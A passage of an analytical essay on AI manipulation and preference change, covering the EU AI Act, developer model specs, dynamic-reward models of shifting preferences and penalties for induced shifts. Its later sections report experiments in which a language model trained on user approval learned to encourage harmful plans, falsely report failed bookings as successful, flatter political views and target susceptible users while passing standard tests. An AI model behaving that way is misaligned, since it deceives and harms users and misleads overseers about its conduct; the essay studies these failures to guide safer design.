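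The harm threshold is the main reason people who disagree about values can accept the ban. According to the guidelines, harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors including its severity, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Ruth and Tom both think that losing a home is harmful, but they might disagree about a man whom an AI system deceived into joining a monastery. He has given up his salary and his hopes of a family. Tom may see this as a serious loss, while Ruth may see it as a blessing, though she objects to the deception. So the threshold avoids many disputes by limiting the ban to harms that nearly everyone recognises, but it doesn't avoid them in cases like this, where people's values determine whether they see any harm.

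In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, so members from rival parties must have supported it. This is some evidence that people with opposed values can agree on such a rule. But they were voting on the whole Act, and some may have disliked this article or never thought about it.

### Did the final text protect preferences?

Franklin and colleagues complained that the draft Act protected only people's behaviour. They argued that preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a system could distort someone's preferences now and harmfully change her behaviour much later. Until then, a regulator would find no distorted behaviour. They proposed that the Act expressly prohibit systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences.

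The final text doesn't adopt this proposal. Like the draft, it refers to distorted behaviour and to a decision a person would not otherwise have taken. It does protect the ability to make informed decisions, which goes beyond outward behaviour, but only where a harmful decision results or is reasonably likely to result. Suppose an AI-driven feed gradually teaches Tom to despise religious people, and five years later he refuses to hire one. The Act sets no deadline for the decision, so a regulator could try to trace the refusal back to the feed. Proving the connection would be very difficult, which is the gap Franklin and colleagues described.

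They are right about the gap, but their remedy would make the rule much harder to agree on. They define preferences to include unconscious and automatic processes that make someone like or dislike a thing. On that definition, any jingle that makes a soap seem slightly nicer changes a preference, so regulators would have to decide which changes are distortions. Regulators can at least judge a decision by asking whether Ruth would have sent the money if she had known the truth, but to judge a preference that formed over five years, they would need a baseline that nobody has. They would also need to say what harm a changed preference does before anyone acts on it, and Ruth's and Tom's answers would probably depend on which way the preference had moved.

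### What two AI developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document about how they want their models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

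Earlier versions contained more direct rules against manipulation. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment not to allow the company's models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. The words "targeted or scaled" suggest propaganda campaigns more than a single misleading answer. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the company's aims for its models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

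The rule about agendas resembles accounts of manipulation that depend on the influencer's aims. It is relatively neutral, because an agenda can be improper whether it favours missions or the climate. The value of human agency is closer to Renzo's view of persuasion as helping people respond to their reasons, and it leaves more room for disagreement. If Ruth asks for help planning a donation and the model mentions criticisms of missionary work, Tom may think it has strengthened her ability to choose, while Ruth may think it has tried to talk her out of her faith.

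A more specific rule deals with flattery of a user's opinions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users may explicitly ask the model for a particular perspective, but it should not infer that they want one from what they would probably like to hear. Even if Tom clearly hopes to hear that his campaign is effective, he should get an objective answer unless he asks for an advocate's view. Ruth and Tom could apply this rule to each other's conversations fairly easily.

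Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is "accurate and relevant", but it must not use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

These sentences combine several of the philosophical accounts. "Bypass" comes from the first, the ban on exploiting weaknesses resembles part of Rudinow's definition, and the requirement that emotional appeals be accurate resembles Noggle's norms. The word "illegitimate" makes the definition partly moralised, although the list of permitted methods explains some of what the word means. An accurate appeal to guilt would have to match how bad the person's conduct is, so the circularity objection applies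 again. If someone asks Claude whether to keep eating meat, the people who train it have to decide whether an appeal to guilt would be accurate. Anthropic reduces the number of such decisions by asking Claude to offer balanced perspectives and, by default, not to share its own opinions on contested political topics.

*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a rule of thumb that treats discomfort about disclosing an influence as a warning sign, much like Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test. Anthropic similarly defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people would not consent to if they understood what was happening. This standard depends on what the target would consent to, so Ruth and Tom can each apply it without judging the other's values.

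Anthropic also takes an approach close to Sunstein's. To help people without imposing a view of what is good for them, Claude may draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom". In the constitution's examples, people often see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Anthropic offers no theory to connect these common judgements about familiar conduct. Incompletely theorised agreements work best for judgements of this kind, though "manipulation" is less specific than the other terms.

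The constitution's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. If Tom asks Claude to write a letter that will make his neighbours feel guilty about flying, the rule against manipulation doesn't apply. Claude has to weigh the letter's possible harms and benefits instead, and people who disagree about flying will weigh them differently.

Each company wrote and interprets its own rules, so neither document is an agreement between opposed parties. Using ChatGPT or Claude doesn't show that Ruth or Tom accepts the rules, which they may never have read. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

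### From conduct to preferences

If every AI system obeyed all of these rules, Ruth's assistant would never lie to her about the hospital or exploit her fears. But it would still find in her bank records a monthly gift that began with someone else's misleading film. A rule about what the assistant may do to her doesn't determine how it should treat a preference she already has. The European ban wouldn't determine that either, even if an AI system had made the film and the authorities had fined its makers.

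Both developers give some guidance on existing preferences. Anthropic wants Claude to accept forms of reliance on it that people "would endorse on reflection", and warns it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new version explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Infobae gives the example of a model comparing job offers for someone who once said she valued predictable hours. The model may use that preference if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it.

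Under all of this guidance, a preference's authority depends on what the person accepts now or would endorse on reflection, not on how the preference arose. Structural views of autonomy use much the same test. The assistant therefore doesn't have to investigate childhoods and films, but the test shares those views' usual weakness, which is that a thorough manipulator can also produce the endorsement.

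The English law of undue influence reaches further. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, promised to obey its superior and given the sisterhood her property. The sisterhood's rules also discouraged her from seeking outside advice. After leaving, she asked for the remaining property back. The Court of Appeal held that she could have recovered it for undue influence if she had not waited so long. Lord Justice Lindley observed that no court had ever tried to define undue influence. So judges can decide what should happen to a gift without agreeing on a definition. But the gift stood unless she asked for it back, and the judges did not have to decide whether her devotion had really been her own.

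Ruth and Tom might agree on a similar rule for their assistant. If it has good evidence that someone lied to one of them about a fact behind a regular payment, it must tell whoever was deceived and ask again whether to continue the payment. Ruth could accept this because she hates false witness, and Tom because he wants people to think for themselves. They are much less likely to agree that the assistant may reduce the payment without asking, because they would then have to agree on how much a preference's origin matters.

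## How could an AI apply such a test while learning preferences?

The rule that Ruth and Tom might accept for their assistant applies only when the assistant has good evidence of a lie. Usually the assistant has only a record of their choices, and it may change what they want while it is learning about them. To apply the filter proposal, an AI would need a model of people in which preferences can change, and a way to identify the changes it should disregard. Computer scientists have made more progress on modelling how preferences change than on identifying which changes to disregard.

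### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states of the world, the actions the AI can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Using the reward function to represent what a person wants means assuming that she will always want the same things.

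Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped this assumption. Their "dynamic reward" MDP has five parts:

- the possible states of the world
- the person's possible cognitive states, which include her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things
- the actions the AI can take
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action
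- a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

The transition function covers the person as well as the world, so an action can change what the person wants. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Each video is scored by the values Bob has when he sees it, so the first scores −100 and each later one scores 100. An AI that maximises the total will convert him if there are more than two rounds. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by both Bob's original values and his new ones.

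They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If her new values allow a clearly higher average score than her old ones, an AI that adds up her scores as she goes along has an incentive to change her if it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this kind of problem. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes users' trust in the platform later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

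### Two rounds of a feed

Suppose a feed has two rounds and can show Ruth either A or B in each. She values A at 5 and B at 3. If she sees B in the first round, she comes to value A at 2 and B at 9. Nothing else changes her values before the second round.

| Shown | Judged by her values at the time | Judged by her initial values | Judged by her changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
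| A, then B | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| B, then A | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| B, then B | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The feed should show B twice if Ruth's values at the time count, and A twice if her initial values do. Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose verdict counts. The next table applies them to Ruth. It assumes that without the feed, her values would have stayed the same and she would have seen nothing of value to her under either set of values.

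| Notion of alignment | Which values count | Choice for Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | B, B | Rewards the AI for making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | B, B | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | A, A | Can lock her into them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | A, A | Gives up on improvements that only the AI could bring about |
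| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | A, A | Often leaves the AI able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring later rounds | A, A | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those that someone has picked as correct | Depends on who picks | Requires taking a side |
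| ParetoUD | All of them | Any of the four | May allow only doing nothing |

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, requires a policy to score at least as high as the AI doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then rejects any policy if another that meets this requirement scores higher under some of those functions and no lower under the rest. All four of Ruth's options pass, so ParetoUD doesn't help the feed choose between them. But if she would otherwise have used a chronological feed that showed her A twice, only A, A passes, because every other option scores less than 10 by her initial values. The feed's choice therefore depends on what would have happened without it, which is the baseline problem again.

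Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Even sticking to a person's initial values doesn't always prevent influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

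Whether a notion is too cautious or too permissive also depends on what A and B are. If B is choral singing, a feed that only ever shows A keeps Ruth from music she would have loved. But many people would say that a feed that shows B twice has made her worse off if B is videos of strangers shouting at each other. The numbers are the same in both stories. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that the influence on Bob can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics. They suggest that the right notion of alignment sometimes can't be identified from the formal structure alone. So although the model can use a judgement about which changes to disregard, somebody has to supply that judgement.

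### Two accounts, two policies

The accounts of manipulation could supply the verdict, but they don't always agree. Suppose the feed shows film B to Ruth first because its designers know that B changes people, and it does so without telling her. B is accurate, and her new enthusiasm fits the facts. On the hidden-influence account, the change is manipulation, so the feed should go by her initial values and show A twice. On the trickery account, nobody has led her into a faulty state of mind, so the feed should go by her new values and show B twice.

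Now suppose a notice above B explains why the feed chose it and how it tends to affect people, but the film is designed to leave viewers far more frightened than the facts warrant. The change is now manipulation on the trickery account but not on the hidden-influence account, at least if the notice makes her aware of what is affecting her. So the two policies swap places, though again none of the numbers has changed.

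An engineer might treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If *p* is the probability that the change is manipulation, showing B twice is worth 12(1 − *p*) + 6*p*, or 12 − 6*p*. Showing A twice is worth 10 either way, so it is better whenever *p* is more than one third. This approach is sensible when the doubt is about facts, such as whether the film's makers knew that a figure was false. It is less helpful when the two accounts disagree, because the engineer could not learn which account to use from further evidence about Ruth or the film. *p* would then measure how much the engineer trusts each account.

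### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

The AI could look for features that often go with manipulation instead of choosing one definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four of these features in the context of systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions to their effects and on to its reward. If a path runs through the person's preferences, the system has an incentive to change them. Ruth's feed has this incentive if its designers train it on the two-round total, because changing her preferences raises the total from 10 to 12. The incentive disappears if they train it only on her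 next response. But a system may never act on an incentive, and it can behave manipulatively without one, for example by chance.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One possible test is to alter the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. If B stopped changing Ruth's values and the feed then stopped opening with B, that would suggest the feed had been showing B in order to change her values. The test is harder to run on a language model, because researchers can't easily tell what the model predicts about the people it talks to.

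The hidden-influence account relies on covertness. The obvious way to measure covertness is to ask the person what she noticed, but she may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may prompt her to say that the system influenced her.

To measure harm, researchers have to compare how the person is doing with how she would have been doing otherwise, so they again need a baseline. They also need a view of what makes her better or worse off, and Ruth and Tom may disagree about that.

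Incentives and intent are facts about the system, so they are most useful to a developer who wants to prevent manipulation. They help less in deciding how much weight to give a preference someone already has, because a feed can mislead a person even if it has no incentive to change her.

Later tests also measure the system's behaviour separately from its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India interacted with an AI about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues (its "propensity") and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed (its "efficacy"). This is better than measuring only whether people changed their minds, since a model could also change minds by giving good reasons. But someone still had to decide which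 cues were manipulative.

### Manipulation that approval teaches

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that such incentives can affect what a model learns. The researchers started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played its users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

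They did this in four settings, and the model learned to do something harmful in each:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- When it tried to book a ticket and the system returned an error, it said that the booking had gone through.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users revealed their political views, it agreed with them, however extreme they were.

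In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most of the simulated users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

This is a serious problem for an AI that learns from approval, because the users it manipulates are the ones giving the approval. If Ruth were one of the 2%, her thumbs-up would look to the developer like good evidence of what she wanted. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, so its explanations would not have been a reliable warning either.

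The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues admit that some of their simulated users were unrealistic, but they argue that the danger is real if even a small minority of people give similar feedback. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, though even these were small. The study shows that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often companies' chatbots manipulate people.

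There is evidence outside simulations of a milder problem, called sycophancy. Models trained on human feedback sometimes pander to users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In 2024 Williams and colleagues thought it unclear how much of this came from feedback and how much from the text that models learn from first. Researchers still seem divided, judging by the titles of two later papers, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). Both could contribute. In Williams's therapy setting, at least, the model behaved well before it was trained on approval and badly afterwards.

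### Penalising induced shifts

One remedy is to penalise a system for changing people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The developer first trains a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. The developer then picks "safe shifts", changes that probably aren't a problem. The researchers' main candidate is the way preferences would change under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender. Finally, the developer penalises the new recommender for moving people's preferences away from the safe shifts.

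The penalty depends on how much less people would have valued the same items if their preferences had shifted only in safe ways. Suppose Ruth's values would not have changed under random recommendations. Showing her B twice is worth 12 by the values she has at the time but 6 by her original values, a gap of 6. Showing her A twice is worth 10 by both, so there is no gap. If the feed subtracts the gap multiplied by a weight *w*, B, B scores 12 − 6*w* and A, A scores 10. The feed then chooses A, A if *w* is above one third. This is the engineer's earlier formula with a weight in place of a probability, so the penalty in effect treats every departure from the safe shifts as equally likely to be manipulation.

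In simulations, the recommender with the penalty did best on the researchers' measure. One that considered only the next choice did 40% worse, and one trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse than that. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will also penalise harmless changes. Ashton and Franklin find the idea promising but object that it ignores whether users welcome a change.

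The method also can't correct for anything that happened before the data begin. Suppose Ruth joins the platform a year after she saw the misleading film about the mission hospital. Her history doesn't include the film, so the system will treat the preference the film produced as part of her natural starting point. If the feed later showed her posts that corrected the film's figure and she lost interest in the hospital, the system might penalise the feed for changing her preference.

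A longer record of choices would help only a little. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices within about two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and on average people changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time, more often for the harder pairs. Some people also came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices whether these people had worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later choices, or were tired, in which case it arguably should not.

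In that study, nobody was trying to manipulate the participants, and the researchers knew every pair each person had seen. Ruth's assistant knows much less about her and would have to detect influences that people may have deliberately hidden. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That would help with honest changes of mind, but a person can't report that she was lied to if she still believes the lie.

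Other people also complicate the baseline. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this line of work from one user to a population, and finds effects that models of individuals don't easily predict. If a feed has changed Ruth's friends, switching off her own feed, even in a simulation, won't show what she would have wanted in a world without the feed.

### Asking people which changes they want

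Ashton and Franklin would have the system learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences or about how those may change. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure likes something but wishes she didn't. Franklin and colleagues use a separate term, "preference-change preferences", for views about which methods may change a person. Tom might be happy for an argument, but not a catchy tune, to change his mind about nuclear power.

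Before showing an item, a recommender could tell the user how the item is likely to change her and ask whether she minds. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classifications, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it. A recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals and he says he doesn't, it can treat the evenings he spent watching them as an anomaly.

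This works well for the two-round feed. Before the first round, the feed tells Ruth that B tends to make people like B much more and A less. It then shows B twice if she is happy with that and A twice if she isn't. Nobody has to decide whether B is worth wanting, and Tom could use the same procedure.

Ashton and Franklin concede, however, that a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences first. Suppose the feed has three rounds, and Ruth would say no if asked about B today. The feed could open with C, a video about people who found new passions late in life, which is worth 4 to her and makes her more open to change. It could then ask about B, and she would say yes. Scored by her values at the time of each video, the sequence C, B, B is worth 4 + 3 + 9 = 16, while showing A three times is worth 15. A feed that maximised this score would therefore open with C, even though it asked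 for her consent and respected her answer.

The feed could ask her once at the start and hold her to that answer, but this would lock her in much as initial reward does. It could also ask permission before showing C, but then it would have to decide which of her attitudes to consult. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are generally more stable than ordinary preferences and so may be difficult to change, but they leave open how difficult.

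To get Ruth's consent, the feed also needs a good model of how B changes people like her, so that it can warn her about the effect. It would have to predict the effects of thousands of posts, and she would probably stop reading the warnings long before the last one. As Franklin and colleagues note, a weak meta-preference also should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

### Learning from reflective judgements

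The AI could instead learn from the judgements people make after they've had time to think, and ignore their clicks and quick ratings. Kanwal and Tran, who build on the dynamic reward model, want AI systems to keep changes in people's values coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in evidence and "bounded against manipulation". These aims are attractive, but an AI can meet the last one only if it can already recognise manipulation.

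Ruth's score depends on when she is asked to reflect. If the feed asks her after she has seen B, she will answer with her changed values and give B, B a score of 18. If it asks her beforehand, she will give it 6, even if she thinks carefully both times. People can also disagree about what counts as good reflection. Philosophers and economists often suggest full information, plenty of time and no pressure, but Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. Ruth might trust a decision she reached in prayer, while Tom might trust one he reached after an argument with a well-informed opponent.

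No one can reflect on every post, so the developer would have to train a second model, a judge, to predict what people would say on reflection. If the judge is trained on onlookers' verdicts, it will probably reproduce their tendency to see a person's true self in whatever the onlookers themselves value. If the verdicts come from the developer's instructions instead, the judge will apply the developer's idea of manipulation to both Ruth and Tom, whether or not they share it.

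Williams and colleagues tried using another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data before the chatbot could learn from them. They tested a version of the judge with a general instruction and one with a longer set of principles. They also tried a five-point scale of harm, and training the chatbot to avoid the conversations that the judge rejected. The filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but learned to talk people out of booking, such as by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

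The judge was better at catching plain lies than misleading emphasis, which people also tend to agree less about when judging manipulation. A developer could have people like Ruth and people like Tom judge the same conversations, without telling them which cause each conversation served. The judge would learn only from the verdicts the two groups shared and would refer other cases to the user. Those shared verdicts would include many examples of invented figures and concealed sponsors, but few of appeals to guilt.
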